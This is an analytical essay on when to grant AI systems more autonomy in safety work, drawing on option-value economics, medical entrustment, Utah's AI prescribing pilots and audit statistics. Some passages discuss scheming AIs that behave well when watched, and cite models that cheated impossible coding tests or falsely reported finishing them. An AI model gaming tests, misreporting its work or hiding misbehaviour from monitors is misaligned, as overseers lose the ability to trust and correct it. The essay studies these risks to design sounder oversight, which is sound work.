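Recovery from an agent's mistakes is underdeveloped. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep a memory between tasks, calls rollback the rarest capability. Most of the systems it covers don't record which decisions relied on which memory, so someone who discovers that a memory was false can correct it but has no list of actions to repair.

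### What it is worth to keep a choice open

Two economics papers explain why an irreversible decision deserves more caution than its expected value suggests. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied whether to develop a natural area. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, examined a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. In both cases people can preserve the land now and still build later, but they can't restore it once they have built on it.

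Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, restate the argument in a model with two periods. Building now brings a known benefit B in the first period. In the second, it brings a gain G with probability p, or a loss L with probability 1 − p. Building now is therefore worth B + pG − (1 − p)L. A planner who waits and learns which case holds will build only in the good one, so waiting is worth pG. Waiting is better if

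(1 − p)L > B

The planner should wait if the expected loss avoided is larger than the benefit given up. A planner who ignores the chance to learn undervalues waiting by an amount called the quasi-option value, which in this model is the smaller of pG and (1 − p)L. Similarly, Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't mind risk. Later work found exceptions. According to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, the effect holds widely but can fail if people are very reluctant to trade benefits now for benefits later.

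Irreversible decisions can still be justified. Fisher and Hanemann stress that the planner should build at once if B is larger than the expected loss.

The same reasoning applies to a safety approval that nobody can take back, such as releasing a model's weights. Suppose approval gains 100 with probability 0.95 and loses 1,000 otherwise. Approving now is worth

0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 45

Waiting a month costs 10. If the approval would be a mistake, the month's work reveals this with probability d, and the developer then refuses. Waiting is worth

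0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × (1 − d) × 1,000 − 10 = 35 + 50d

Waiting is better than approving now only if d is greater than 0.2. With a perfect check, waiting is worth 85, nearly twice as much as approving now. If the month's tests could not have found the problem, d is zero and the developer loses 10 by waiting. Ben Bernanke's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1980) gives the general rule: invest only when the cost of deferring exceeds the expected value of the information gained by waiting. In this example, that value is 50d.

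The example is more realistic if checks also raise false alarms. If a fraction f of good approvals fail the check and the developer permanently refuses them, waiting is worth 35 + 50d − 95f. If one in ten good approvals fails the check, d has to exceed 0.39.

The other change is to raise the loss from a wrong approval to 10,000. Approving now is then worth −405, so the developer should compare waiting with refusing outright, which is worth 0. Waiting and then approving if the check finds no problem is worth −415 + 500d, which beats refusal only if d exceeds 0.83. A mediocre check could justify a month's delay in the first case, but here the developer should refuse. When the stakes are higher, the developer needs a better detector, and spending more time with a poor one is no substitute.

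Whether a developer learns by waiting depends on what it is unsure about. Fisher and Hanemann distinguish learning that needs no development, such as biological research on a forest's plants, from learning that does, such as drilling a well to see whether there is oil. The second kind strengthens the case for doing a little now. A safety team can learn in this way from a limited release to a few hundred users or a narrow grant of authority to an AI. But a scheming AI might reveal itself only when it has an opportunity worth taking, and a test that gives it one may itself cause a disaster.

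A developer can also make the approval easier to undo. Suppose withdrawing a bad release cuts the loss from 1,000 to 100, but only if somebody notices the problem in time, which happens with probability n. Approving now is then worth 45 + 45n, so the ability to withdraw adds 22.5 if people would notice half the time and nothing if they would never notice.

### How reversible choices add up

Anthropic's figures and the five-class scheme both apply to individual actions. A series of actions may be impractical to undo as a whole, even if people could undo each one on its own.

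A reversible decision can become hard to undo partly because other work comes to depend on it. In the triage example, the AI closes about 360 cases a month. Rereading one might take 20 minutes, so each closure is easy to reverse. After six months, rereading all of the roughly 2,160 closed cases would take 720 hours, or 18 weeks of one person's time. If logs are kept for 90 days, about half of the cases no longer have any. By then colleagues have also adjusted tests and written reports assuming that the closed cases were harmless. Reopening the cases doesn't correct those reports, and somebody would first have to trace which reports relied on them.

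Decisions also become harder to undo as the alternatives disappear. A team can recover from choosing the wrong experiment only while someone still knows how to run the other one and the model it was meant for is still available. After a year of such choices, the specialists in the neglected line of research may have changed jobs. Each choice also influences what looks worth studying next, so the AI can come to shape the research agenda without anyone deciding that it should. A reader of *three thoughts on civilisational handoff*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, adds that institutions can still formally exist after the people in them have lost the skill to take the work back.

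The most serious case is a successor trained on the results. Suppose the developer uses the 2,160 closed cases to train its next model to recognise harmless behaviour. If the old AI was wrong about one kind of anomaly, the new model learns the same mistake. When it takes over the sorting, its verdicts match the old ones, so there is no disagreement that might expose the error. The detection lag grows just as reversal becomes harder. The developer can still delete the new model, but that helps less once the model has chosen training data for its own successor.

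Greenblatt, by contrast, hopes that the first AIs would improve their successors. In his essay for Redwood Research, he calls this a "Basin of Good Deference", in which each generation of AIs also remains corrigible, meaning open to correction by the people responsible. He is fairly confident that something like this exists but unsure how hard it is to reach. Training that passes good judgment on to a successor would also pass on mistakes, so the argument depends on the first generation or people being able to find that generation's mistakes.

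The grant can limit this accumulation. It could bar the developer from training a successor on the AI's verdicts until people have rechecked a sample of them, and require the developer to keep logs as long as anything depends on them. At every renewal, the signatories could also estimate how much work it would take to undo everything the AI has decided so far. If that is more than they could manage, they should stop treating the next closure as reversible, even if a single case is easy to reopen.

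### Power that nobody can take back

In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for Claude, setting out the values and behaviour it intends the model to have (as described in the critical essay *Corporations Constitute Intelligence*, 2026). In it, Anthropic says it expects to give AIs more autonomy as its trust in them grows, but it treats giving them irrevocable power over high-stakes matters as a substantially further step.

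This works like the ceiling in a grant, since a good record alone can't justify an arrangement that people can't end. The position is easiest to apply when somebody proposes to hand over such power, for instance by giving an AI sole control of the systems that could shut it down. It is harder to apply to the successor in the triage example, where every grant expires but the developer may still be unable to do without the AI by then.

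Redwood Research's proposal draws a similar boundary but hands much more work to AIs. Greenblatt wants the AIs to deal with the dangers of powerful AI while "preserving option value" and leaving people to make long-run decisions about values, such as how to govern the Earth. The AIs would run almost everything but still answer to a group of humans.

Not everyone wants to keep that option. The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, argues that AIs should eventually make most high-stakes decisions because they could become wiser, more capable and faster than people. The essay also recommends moving in steps, with an AI first doing well at lower-stakes decisions, such as running a company, and people then spending a period making the largest decisions mostly in consultation with AI. AIs would probably end up with political rights, which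 would be very hard for people to take back.

The essay also sets a "no lock-in" condition, which requires the AI to be willing to revise its values after reflection but doesn't give people a way to withdraw their trust. Bentham's Bulldog relies mainly on the AI to correct its own errors after a handover, whereas Greenblatt wants people to keep the ability to correct it. Greenblatt's position seems stronger on alignment decisions, because the AI's judgment may be wrong in ways nobody has noticed, and a safeguard that depends on the same judgment would probably miss those errors too.

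### When delay cannot be undone either

Waiting also closes options. The OECD notes in its discussion of quasi-option value that both the costs and the benefits of a policy can be irreversible. For example, money spent on a fishing fleet is hard to recover because the boats have few other uses. Similarly, if a safety team has a three-month lead over a competitor and uses all of it on tests, it can't get those months back.

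Redwood Research's essay gives the strongest reasons for haste. Greenblatt lists dangers from outside the developer, including misaligned AI at other companies, foreign adversaries and terrorists. He thinks these dangers might sometimes mean that pushing an AI's capabilities past the point where people can remain confident it is aligned would reduce total risk. Bentham's Bulldog raises a different worry about delay, that acting to prevent a handover in the near term could make one less likely ever to happen.

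The worked case can include this objection. Suppose that waiting carries its own probability r of an irreversible loss of 1,000, perhaps because a less careful competitor gets there first. Waiting then pays only if

50d > 10 + 1,000r

If r is 1%, d has to exceed 0.4 instead of 0.2. If r is above 4%, even a perfect check doesn't justify the delay. So the objection is correct in principle, and always waiting before an irreversible decision would sometimes be a mistake.

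It matters a lot who estimates r. The company earns money from a release, and a scheming AI would gain from a wider grant, so both have a motive to exaggerate the danger of delay. Someone without such a motive should make the estimate, and should count only dangers that the decision would reduce. For example, a competitor's progress is a reason to approve a release only if the release would reduce the danger from that competitor.

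A developer under pressure can often take a smaller step. It can offer a model on its own servers, where it can still withdraw access, and decide later whether to release the weights. It can also give an AI authority to stop things but not to start them. An AI that suspects a training run has gone wrong could pause the run at once and leave the restart to a person, since a mistaken pause would only leave some computers idle. This authority would need an exception for anything that is dangerous to interrupt, such as the monitoring system during an attack.

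## What medical training and professional licensing teach about earned autonomy

Teaching hospitals have to let trainees treat patients before anyone can be sure they are competent, because trainees can't learn otherwise. But patients get hurt if supervisors give trainees independence too early. Medical educators hand over one kind of work at a time, which closely resembles a grant of deference to an AI.

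In 2005 Olle ten Cate, who studies medical education in Utrecht, proposed dividing a profession into entrustable professional activities, or EPAs. An EPA is a unit of work that supervisors can hand over to a trainee who has shown the competence to do it unsupervised. It can be as small as taking a patient's temperature or as large as running a ward. In *The recommended description of an entrustable professional activity* (2020), ten Cate and Taylor add that it must contribute to patient care without needing to be checked again. A student whose supervisor reviews every diagnosis before anyone acts on it is doing a useful exercise, but the supervisor hasn't entrusted the student with anything. Likewise, in the triage example, a judgment that someone reviews before anyone acts on it is advice rather than a decision others defer to.

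A full EPA description states what the activity covers, what the trainee must know, what evidence counts, how much supervision to expect at each stage of training, and when the permission expires if the trainee stops practicing the activity. It also lists what can go wrong, which the anomaly grant does not. Ten Cate and Taylor added that list because people who assess trainees tend to think about the trainee's career and forget future patients. A safety team could add a similar list to its grant, since the people who sign it will know the AI's record better than they know the dangers.

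### One trainee and one operation

Ten Cate and Taylor's worked example is managing patients with cataract, which trainee eye surgeons learn under decreasing supervision. The risks include a tear in the capsule around the lens during the operation and a detached retina afterwards. At level 1 the trainee only watches. At level 2 she operates with a supervisor in the room. At level 3 the supervisor leaves the room but can return quickly. At level 4 she works unsupervised, and at level 5 she supervises more junior trainees.

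A supervisor might watch a surgical trainee perform two operations well, then tell her to start the third by herself. This is ad hoc entrustment, a decision about one patient on one day. Formal entrustment, which educators call "summative", allows her to treat similar patients by herself from then on. A committee makes that decision, and it needs more than one supervisor's impression. It considers direct observations, her patients' records and the opinions of several people she has worked with, who may include nurses and patients.

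The committee also hears how she handled structured conversations in which supervisors ask whether she knows what to do, has the background knowledge and understands the risks, and what she would do if a case turned out to be unusual. For most smaller activities, Utrecht's medical school requires two recent satisfactory conversations and two satisfactory observations before a student can move to indirect supervision.

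A fixed number of cases is a poor substitute for the committee's judgment. Ten Cate and Taylor cite a study of trainees learning colonoscopy. The usual rule required 140 supervised procedures before independence, but it took 500 before every trainee in the study succeeded 90% of the time. Ten Cate and Taylor have also seen committees calculate competence from the number of completed assessments, which led to worse decisions.

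Formal entrustment can become out of date. Directors of surgical programmes report that trainees' skills decline markedly during research fellowships of one to three years. A trainee who moves to a hospital with more complex patients may also need closer supervision again for a while, even though her certificate is still valid. An AI's record at sorting anomalies can become out of date too, because the models it examines change, although the AI doesn't lose skill through lack of practice.

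Safety teams could borrow medicine's distinction between ad hoc and formal entrustment. If a busy reviewer approves one batch of closures without reading them, someone should record that the permission covered only that batch, just as ad hoc permission in an operating theatre covers only the current patient.

### What supervisors look for besides skill

Supervisors also judge a trainee's character. Ten Cate and Taylor list five qualities that research has linked to trust in trainees. Capability is the skill itself. Reliability means behaving consistently and conscientiously, and integrity means telling the truth and putting the patient first. A trainee with humility knows her limits, asks for help and learns from mistakes. One with agency acts when something needs doing, even outside her strict duties.

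Humility matters because a supervisor who has left the room can usually help only if the trainee calls. *Theoretical foundations of trust and entrustment in health professions education* (2024), by Gin, Holzhausen and colleagues, treats humility as the main difference between trust in trainees and trust in general. The anomaly grant also relies on humility when it lets the AI refer a difficult case to a person. A developer can test for it by planting cases that no one could settle from the available logs and counting how many the AI refers. An AI that confidently closes these cases isn't ready for less supervision, even if it is accurate on the rest.

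The value placed on agency in medical trainees doesn't transfer well to AI. A supervisor may admire a trainee who deals with a problem outside her formal duties, but an AI that did so could be exceeding the authority it was granted. A developer would want the AI to report the problem and leave the action to someone authorized to take it.

Gin, Holzhausen and colleagues also distinguish trusting someone from betting on them. They use an older theory in which trust depends on ability, integrity and benevolence. Someone placing a bet can assess ability and integrity, but trust also requires believing that the other person means well, which in a hospital includes sharing the aim of caring for the patient.

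Two of the same researchers, Brian Gin and Olle ten Cate, have also applied this theory to AI with other colleagues. *Entrustment and EPAs for Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Gin, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) proposes assessing an AI tool for a particular task on its ability (doing the task accurately), integrity (transparency and honesty) and benevolence (alignment with ethical principles), then using a scale designed for AI to decide how large a role to give it. Its example tasks come from medical education, such as screening medical school applications and appraising the quality of feedback.

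Benevolence is the hardest of these to establish for a safety decision, because it requires that the AI not be scheming, which a good record isn't enough to rule out. Under the gambler's distinction, a developer that has measured only ability and apparent honesty is betting on its AI. The bet may still be reasonable if the stakes are small, as when the AI closes cases that people can reopen.

### How much the ratings show

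Hospitals have collected far more data on supervised autonomy than AI developers have, and the data suggest caution about any single rating. *Dependability of Entrustable Professional Activity Portfolios in Otorhinolaryngology Residency* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) analysed 45,526 ratings of 466 trainee ear, nose and throat surgeons in Taiwan. Differences between trainees accounted for only 26.9% of the variation in ratings. Differences in supervisors' strictness accounted for 10.8%, and supervisors' views of particular trainees for another 10.4%. The largest share, 40.1%, was unexplained and could reflect the patient, the trainee's performance that day or error.

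The researchers then estimated how many ratings a committee would need, using a dependability coefficient that runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means no measurement error. Ten ratings gave a coefficient of 0.65. Reaching 0.80 took 30 ratings, spread over six supervisors, six activities and four settings. A coefficient of 0.80 is a common reference point in testing, but the researchers warn that it isn't a validated standard for promotion.

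No two supervisors in Taiwan independently rated the same encounter, so the study can't directly show how often they would agree. A Canadian study, *Competency-based simulation assessment of resuscitation skills in emergency medicine postgraduate trainees*, had three raters score trainees in the same simulated emergencies at five universities. Agreement ranged from 0.65 to 0.97, where 1 is perfect. Raters can evidently agree quite well when everyone faces the same case.

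Ratings from ordinary work are less informative. In *Avoid reinventing the wheel*, a study of a tool for rating trainees in clinics, the stage of training explained 24% of the variation in ratings and differences between trainees at the same stage explained only 6%, so the ratings may mostly reflect how far along a trainee is. A committee also can't learn much from ratings if nearly everyone gets top marks. In *Teaching and assessing intra-operative consultations in competency-based medical education*, pathology trainees averaged 4.7 out of 5, and differences between them explained 5% of the variation.

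AI developers have an advantage here, because they can give the same 50 anomalies to the AI and to several people working separately. If the people disagree with one another on ten of them, the AI's agreement with any one person means little on those ten.

The link between trainees' ratings and their patients' later outcomes is modest and inconsistent. Studies of this link use Milestones, a set of competence ratings that American training programmes report twice a year, so they test entrustment ratings only indirectly. *Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education Milestone Training Ratings* (Smith, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2024) found that surgeons' ratings near the end of training were associated with their patients' complication rates early in practice. But Kendrick and colleagues studied general surgeons and found no association between ratings and complications or deaths within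 30 days of an operation.

*Trainee-Physician Milestones Ratings and Patient Experience Surveys in Early Unsupervised Practice* (Chen, Mylod and colleagues, 2025) reports that null result. The study followed 1,349 doctors into their first year of practice. Those with higher ratings for professionalism or communication got the best possible survey answer from slightly more of their patients, a difference of 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points depending on the question. The study began with 51,147 trainees but had to exclude most of them because their later workplaces didn't collect the surveys. Everyone it followed had been allowed to practise, so the study can't show how trainees whom supervisors held back would have done.

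Supervisors often don't hold back trainees who perform poorly, a problem educators call "failure to fail". *Failure to fail* (Rudland and Rennie, 2022) describes supervisors who are unwilling or unprepared to report poor performance. It comments on a study by Swails and colleagues, in which low evaluations became rarer over 15 years and junior staff gave fewer of them than senior colleagues. Rudland and Rennie note that better teaching might explain some of the decline.

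*Faculty perspectives on factors influencing the passing of underperforming health profession students* reports a small survey in Pakistan in which 28 of 33 teachers said that poorly performing students still managed to pass. They blamed factors including institutional uncertainty, social pressure and pity. Ten Cate and Taylor offer a simpler explanation, that struggling trainees are promoted by default when there is too little evidence to justify failing them.

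Few reviewers will pity an AI, but they may be reluctant to delay a colleague's project or admit that they can't read 500 files a month. The default matters as much for an AI as for a trainee, so a grant of autonomy should say that supervision stays at its current level when the evidence is insufficient. Then nobody has to prove the AI unfit to keep checking its work.

### Licences for drivers and doctors

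Graduated driver licensing applies the same idea to millions of teenagers. A learner first drives with an adult, then alone with limits on, for example, late-night driving and young passengers, and finally with a full licence. *Graduated Driver Licensing and Fatal Crashes Involving 16- to 19-Year-Old Drivers* (Masten, Foss and Marshall, 2011) compared American states from 1986 to 2007. Where a programme restricted both night driving and passengers, the rate of fatal crashes was 26% lower among 16-year-old drivers than under no programme, but 12% higher among 18-year-olds.

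One possible explanation is that some teenagers waited until 18, when many states' restrictions no longer applied, and then started driving with little practice. The study can't confirm this, but an AI developer could create a similar problem. If the first stage excludes every awkward anomaly, the AI will build an excellent record that contains no evidence about how it handles them. The developer should have the AI give verdicts on these anomalies from the start, while people still make the decisions.

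Licensing also shows how slow institutions are to take autonomy back. American medical boards revoke the licences of well under one in 1,000 doctors in a typical year. In 2011 the advocacy group Public Citizen identified 10,672 doctors whose hospitals had restricted or revoked their right to treat patients there. It found that state medical boards, which alone could act on the doctors' licences, had never taken any action against 55% of them.

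Medical boards can take action long after the first warning signs. Papadakis and colleagues (2005), in *Disciplinary Action by Medical Boards and Prior Behavior in Medical School*, compared 235 disciplined doctors with 469 others from the same schools and years. The disciplined doctors had about three times the odds of having behaved unprofessionally as students. Most students with such a record are never disciplined, so the finding doesn't mean the schools should have expelled them all. But useful information about the disciplined doctors existed years earlier and had little effect on how closely anyone supervised them.

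### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah's pilot with Nolla Health applies this kind of staged entrustment to AI prescribing of topical acne treatments for adults, covering both first prescriptions and refills. Under the plan described in ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. In the second stage, which covers 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them daily afterwards. In the third, physicians check a sample every week. The AI can choose only from preapproved treatments. The company reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in real cases.

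The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives a somewhat different account. In this version, two independent physicians approve each prescription in the first stage. Reviews are weekly in the second stage and monthly in the third, with a sample of at least 10%. To leave the first stage, a pilot needs at least 95% agreement with physicians and must not have missed any "hard stop", a rule that blocks a prescription, for example because the patient is pregnant. The difference between daily and weekly review matters because a systematic mistake could affect a week's patients, rather than a day's, before anyone looked.

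The other pilots have their own conditions. Legion, which renews psychiatric prescriptions, needs more than 98% agreement on its first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah's First-in-the-Nation Regulatory Innovation*. Doctronic's threshold of 250 renewals originally applied to all its medicines together. It now applies to each class separately, so a good record with one class no longer counts towards another, which brings the scheme closer to an EPA. The state also removed two drugs from the list.

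Utah has also set rules for when an AI loses autonomy. In the acne pilot and others that involve starting new treatment, a severe adverse event or critical system failure returns the AI to full physician review, and the company must report the incident within 24 hours. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the agreements are written so that a company gains nothing by referring fewer patients to a physician. Medical supervisors would recognise this as an attempt to protect humility, because a company paid for every case its AI handled alone would have a reason to train the AI to ask for help less often.

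The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it learned of the Doctronic pilot only after the launch, and argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical judgment about doses, side effects and interactions. The Utah Department of Commerce declined to suspend the pilot because a physician was still reviewing every refill. That is a good answer for the first phase, but it doesn't address the later ones, when the AI would make the clinical judgment first. The board has since set up a working group that examines new proposals. Sara Gerke, a law professor whom ASCO AI in Oncology interviewed about the acne pilot, asks whether the AI is a medical device that needs federal approval, which a state can't waive.

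It is too early to say whether the pilots work. About three months after Doctronic's launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received no reports of serious safety incidents and had no robust evidence of benefits. The physicians' disagreements with the AI involved at most minor-to-moderate risk. The pilot was still in its first phase, which required a physician's approval, so the results are weak evidence of how the AI would perform without it.

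### When the supervisor knows less than the trainee

A surgeon supervising a trainee has usually done the operation hundreds of times and can take over if it goes wrong. A safety team, however, may soon supervise an AI that is better than the team at much of the work. If the AI and a reviewer interpret a log differently, the reviewer won't always know which of them is right.

A hospital can appoint a specialist in a field where it has no expert of its own, and the committee that assesses applicants can include people who have never performed the activity. The hospital relies on outside specialists, patients' results and the applicant's record elsewhere. People can likewise check an AI's conclusion that they couldn't have reached themselves, for instance by running the experiment it proposes. They can also test the AI on work in which they have planted errors.

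This reply works for the triage example, where people can reopen a case and rerun the test. It is much weaker for choosing a line of research or judging whether a whole safety assessment is sufficient. A hospital eventually finds out whether the patient can see, but a safety team may not get a comparable result until it has deployed the model. The medical evidence therefore supports staged autonomy mainly for work that people can still judge.

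### Copies that share a mistake

Suppose each of 20 trainees has an independent 5% chance of not knowing that a certain symptom is dangerous. On average one of them will miss it, and the other 19 may catch the mistake. If 20 copies of an AI with the same 5% chance replace them, there is a 95% chance that every copy recognises the symptom and a 5% chance that none does. The expected number of mistakes is the same, but when the copies miss the symptom, no colleague can catch the mistake. Real trainees share textbooks and teachers, so their mistakes aren't fully independent, but trainees differ far more than copies do.

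Copying also makes supervision easier in some ways. A developer who reviews 140 verdicts from one copy gets evidence about every copy with the same instructions and tools, whereas one trainee's 140 colonoscopies are little evidence about the next trainee. The developer can also test the AI on last year's cases, rerun a case any number of times, and correct every copy on the same day.

Repeated mistakes are also easier to catch than isolated ones. If the AI in the triage example wrongly closes ten similar cases a month and people reopen one closure in twenty, they have about a 40% chance of reopening at least one of the wrongly closed cases in the first month and a nearly 80% chance within three. They still have to recognise the error, and another copy of the same AI would probably repeat it if it did the audit instead.

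A developer should therefore use a person or a substantially different model for second opinions, and limit how many cases the AI can decide before audit results come back. Utah's early stages set such a limit by capping the number of patients. The cap is one of the best protections against an AI that makes the same mistake with everyone, though it would matter little if every trainee were different.

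### A licence and a livelihood to lose

A doctor who prescribes carelessly can lose her licence, income and reputation, which gives her a reason to be careful even when no one is watching. An AI has none of these to lose, so it lacks that reason. When an AI makes the decision, an injured patient also has no culprit to sue, and colleagues have nobody who must answer for it.

The threat of losing a licence protects patients less than people may assume, because boards rarely revoke licences and often act late. Patients depend much more on how hospitals select, train and supervise doctors. Fear of punishment can also lead people to hide mistakes. Removing an AI is at least legally simpler than removing a doctor, because the developer needs no hearing. The developer can also suspend every copy at once, provided it has a replacement.

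People can take responsibility for an AI's decisions. In Utah, every AI prescription is issued under a named physician's licence, patients keep the right to sue for malpractice, and companies must self-insure or buy cover that includes the AI's mistakes. In the triage example, the head of safety testing could answer for every case the AI closes, as a senior doctor answers for a trainee.

This restores some accountability but can also assign it to the wrong people. Once Utah's physicians check only a sample, they are responsible for prescriptions they have never seen. That is fair only if they can demand more reviews or stop the AI when they have doubts. Likewise, the head of safety testing should not have to answer for a grant that the company's executives can widen over an objection.

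Holding a person responsible for an AI does not make the AI careful. A trainee has her own reason to ask for help, because her career is at risk, while an AI asks only if its training has made it likely to. A scheming AI may also have something to lose, because discovery could lead to retraining or shutdown. But that would encourage it to behave well when observed and hide what it is doing, which is the opposite of what a licensing board wants from a doctor.

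Personal accountability also works only up to a certain size of harm. A manager whose career is at stake has a serious reason to make sure an anomaly is investigated properly. But no salary or insurance policy could compensate for a catastrophe, so when a wrong decision could cause one, a developer can't justify a higher ceiling on an AI's autonomy by finding someone willing to accept responsibility.

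## Deciding when to give the AI more authority

The anomaly grant requires two signatures before the AI may close cases by itself, but it doesn't specify what evidence the signatories should ask for. They need an estimate of how often the AI makes serious errors, and they need to know that the people who checked its work were paying attention. They also need some reason to expect the AI to behave the same way once it has more authority. If a scheming AI could do real damage in the larger role, they need separate evidence that this AI isn't scheming.

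### What a clean record proves

Suppose auditors recheck n of the AI's verdicts at random and find no serious error, meaning no dangerous case that the AI closed. Let p be the true rate of serious errors. If the audits are independent, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The auditors can look for the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

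p ≈ 3/n

If all n audits come out clean, the rule of three puts a 95% upper bound of 3/n on the true failure rate, because with a higher rate, fewer than one in twenty such sets of audits would be clean.

| Clean audits | Upper bound on the error rate | Serious errors this allows per 500 verdicts | Time needed at 360 audits a month | Time needed at 18 audits a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | 25 | 5 days | 3 months |
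| 300 | 1% | 5 | 25 days | 17 months |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.5 | 8 months | 14 years |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.05 | 7 years | 139 years |

The last two columns match the two supervision levels in the triage example. The developer gets about 360 audits a month while a person reads every closure, but only 18 once the AI closes cases by itself. The developer therefore has to collect most of its evidence while it is still paying for full human review.

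Even 300 clean audits are weak evidence here. They are consistent with up to five serious errors a month among 500 anomalies, but if only two of the 500 are dangerous, the AI could not make that many. An AI that closed every case unread would then get through 300 random audits without a serious error about 30% of the time, because the sample would contain no dangerous cases.

Testing the AI directly on dangerous cases requires far fewer checks than auditing its verdicts at random. Testers can build anomalies from known failures, mix them into the queue and count how many the AI closes. If it catches all of 120 planted cases, its miss rate is at most 2.5% by the rule of three. With two dangerous anomalies in every 500 cases, that means at most one serious error in 10,000 verdicts. Establishing the same bound with random audits would take 30,000 of them.

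This shortcut depends on knowing roughly how common dangerous cases are. If they are five times as common as the developer thinks, the errors are too. The planted cases also have to resemble real ones, and testers can only ensure this for dangers they have already thought of. The developer still needs random audits to find the others.

The rule of three also assumes that the auditors chose the number of audits in advance. If they find one error in 300, the bound rises from 1% to about 1.6%, and getting back to 1% takes about 474 audits in all, with no second error. A team under pressure may prefer to restart the count. If the AI's true error rate stays at 1%, that team will see 300 clean audits in a row after about 1,940 audits on average, or less than six months at 360 a month, so the AI would pass without having improved. The grant should therefore fix the number of audits and limit how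 often the team may restart. It should also count near-identical anomalies from one broken test as a single case, since the AI will probably treat them all alike.

### A rule for promotion and demotion

In *The Digital Apprentice*, Weber and Taneja (2026) propose a rule for moving an AI between levels of supervision. Both work at Pheo, which sells tools of this kind. The AI first observes people at work. It then writes practice drafts that a supervisor reads in full, and later produces work that takes effect once a person approves it. At the top level, it acts by itself under monitoring. The AI has a separate level for each skill, so one that closes coding anomalies by itself might still need approval for its summaries.

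The rule relies on the correction rate, which is the share of the AI's outputs that a person had to correct. The developer measures it over successive batches of equal size. The AI moves up a level only if it meets all of these conditions:

- The correction rate in the latest batch is lower than it was three batches earlier.
- The latest rate is at or below a fixed threshold.
- Enough of the outputs pass an automatic quality score, if the developer has a validated one.
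- A person has authorised the promotion, and there is a record of it.

The AI automatically loses its level of authority if its correction rate rises above a second threshold, or if its inputs look too different from those it has handled before. To regain the level, it has to meet every condition again and get a new authorisation. Demotion should be easier than promotion because an unjustified promotion may let a dangerous case through, whereas an unnecessary demotion makes people spend some extra time reading.

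With batches of 100 closures and a 5% threshold, an AI with correction rates of 12%, 9%, 7% and 4% would qualify. An AI with a 1% correction rate in every batch would not, because its rate isn't falling, and an AI that never needed correction would fail for the same reason. Weber and Taneja want to detect genuine improvement, but a safety team has no reason to prefer an AI that started badly. The team would do better to require a rate that is low and not rising.

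Automatic demotion works worst at the top level, where people check few of the AI's outputs and so have few chances to correct it. In the triage example, with 18 audits a month, a single correction makes the rate 5.6% and would trigger a 5% demotion threshold. An AI that made minor errors in 2% of its closures would then lose its authority in about 30% of months. Averaging over six months would prevent most of these false alarms, but the team would take longer to notice a real decline. The team could demote the AI at once for any serious error and use the six-month average for minor ones.

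The company's pilot used one AI model to score the quality of another's answers, on 40 to 60 prompts at a time, and did not test the promotion rule.

### Few corrections or careless reviewers

A correction rate can fall because the AI has improved or because its reviewers have stopped looking carefully. The rate that people observe is

correction rate = error rate × share of errors that reviewers catch

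Suppose the AI is wrong in 8% of its closures from March to June. In March the reviewers catch 90% of the errors, so they correct 7.2% of closures. By June, after reading hundreds of files that turned out to be fine, they catch only 25% of the errors and correct 2% of closures. Because the correction rate is low and falling, the AI qualifies for more authority, even though it is no more accurate than it was in March.

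Weber and Taneja acknowledge this weakness, which researchers call automation complacency. They recommend "periodic seeded checks", in which someone plants errors to see whether reviewers notice them, but they give no data on how well this works.

For example, someone outside the review team could mix 40 closures known to be wrong into the AI's ordinary recommendations. If the reviewers catch ten, they are catching about 25% of errors, and a 2% correction rate implies a true error rate near 8%. Because the sample is small, the real catch rate could plausibly be between 13% and 41%, which would put the AI's error rate between about 5% and 16%. This estimate is imprecise, but it shows that the 2% correction rate is not a sound basis for giving the AI more authority.

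The rule of three needs the same adjustment. If auditors catch only a share s of serious errors, n clean audits give an upper bound of about 3/(s × n) on the serious error rate. If they catch half, the upper bound after 300 clean audits is 2% instead of 1%.

Planted errors are useful only if they resemble the ones the AI really makes. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents to make some mistakes that human researchers rarely would. For example, an agent might name the file for a scheming test "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Reviewers who are good at catching a colleague's slips may overlook such mistakes. If colleagues invent the planted errors, the reviewers' score will therefore probably overstate how well they catch the AI's errors.

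The AI's own past mistakes are a better source, and the developer can collect them by having someone slowly recheck a sample of old closures. The AI under review should have no part in choosing them. Someone also has to keep a list of the planted cases and remove them before anyone acts on them.

The developer could also hide the AI's verdict on some cases until the reviewer has reached their own. This takes longer than approving a recommendation, but the reviewer can't just click "agree".

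### Why a record may not carry over

Accurate test results can still have little bearing on the decision at hand. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, therefore proposes checking both whether evidence is valid and whether it applies to present conditions. An AI's authority would grow or shrink within its ceiling as the applicable evidence changes. For example, a trading agent that people approved for normal markets may lose some authority during a severe disruption, even though the agent has not changed. Shajari has tried this only in a simulated trading system.

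Giving an AI more authority often means giving it harder work, and its record on easier work may not apply. Bowkis and colleagues point out that current models seem to misbehave more on harder tasks. They cite results from impossible coding tasks, where Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default. In 29% of samples, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported that it had finished. Impossible tasks are an extreme case, but a safety team will sometimes give its AI questions that the available evidence can't settle.

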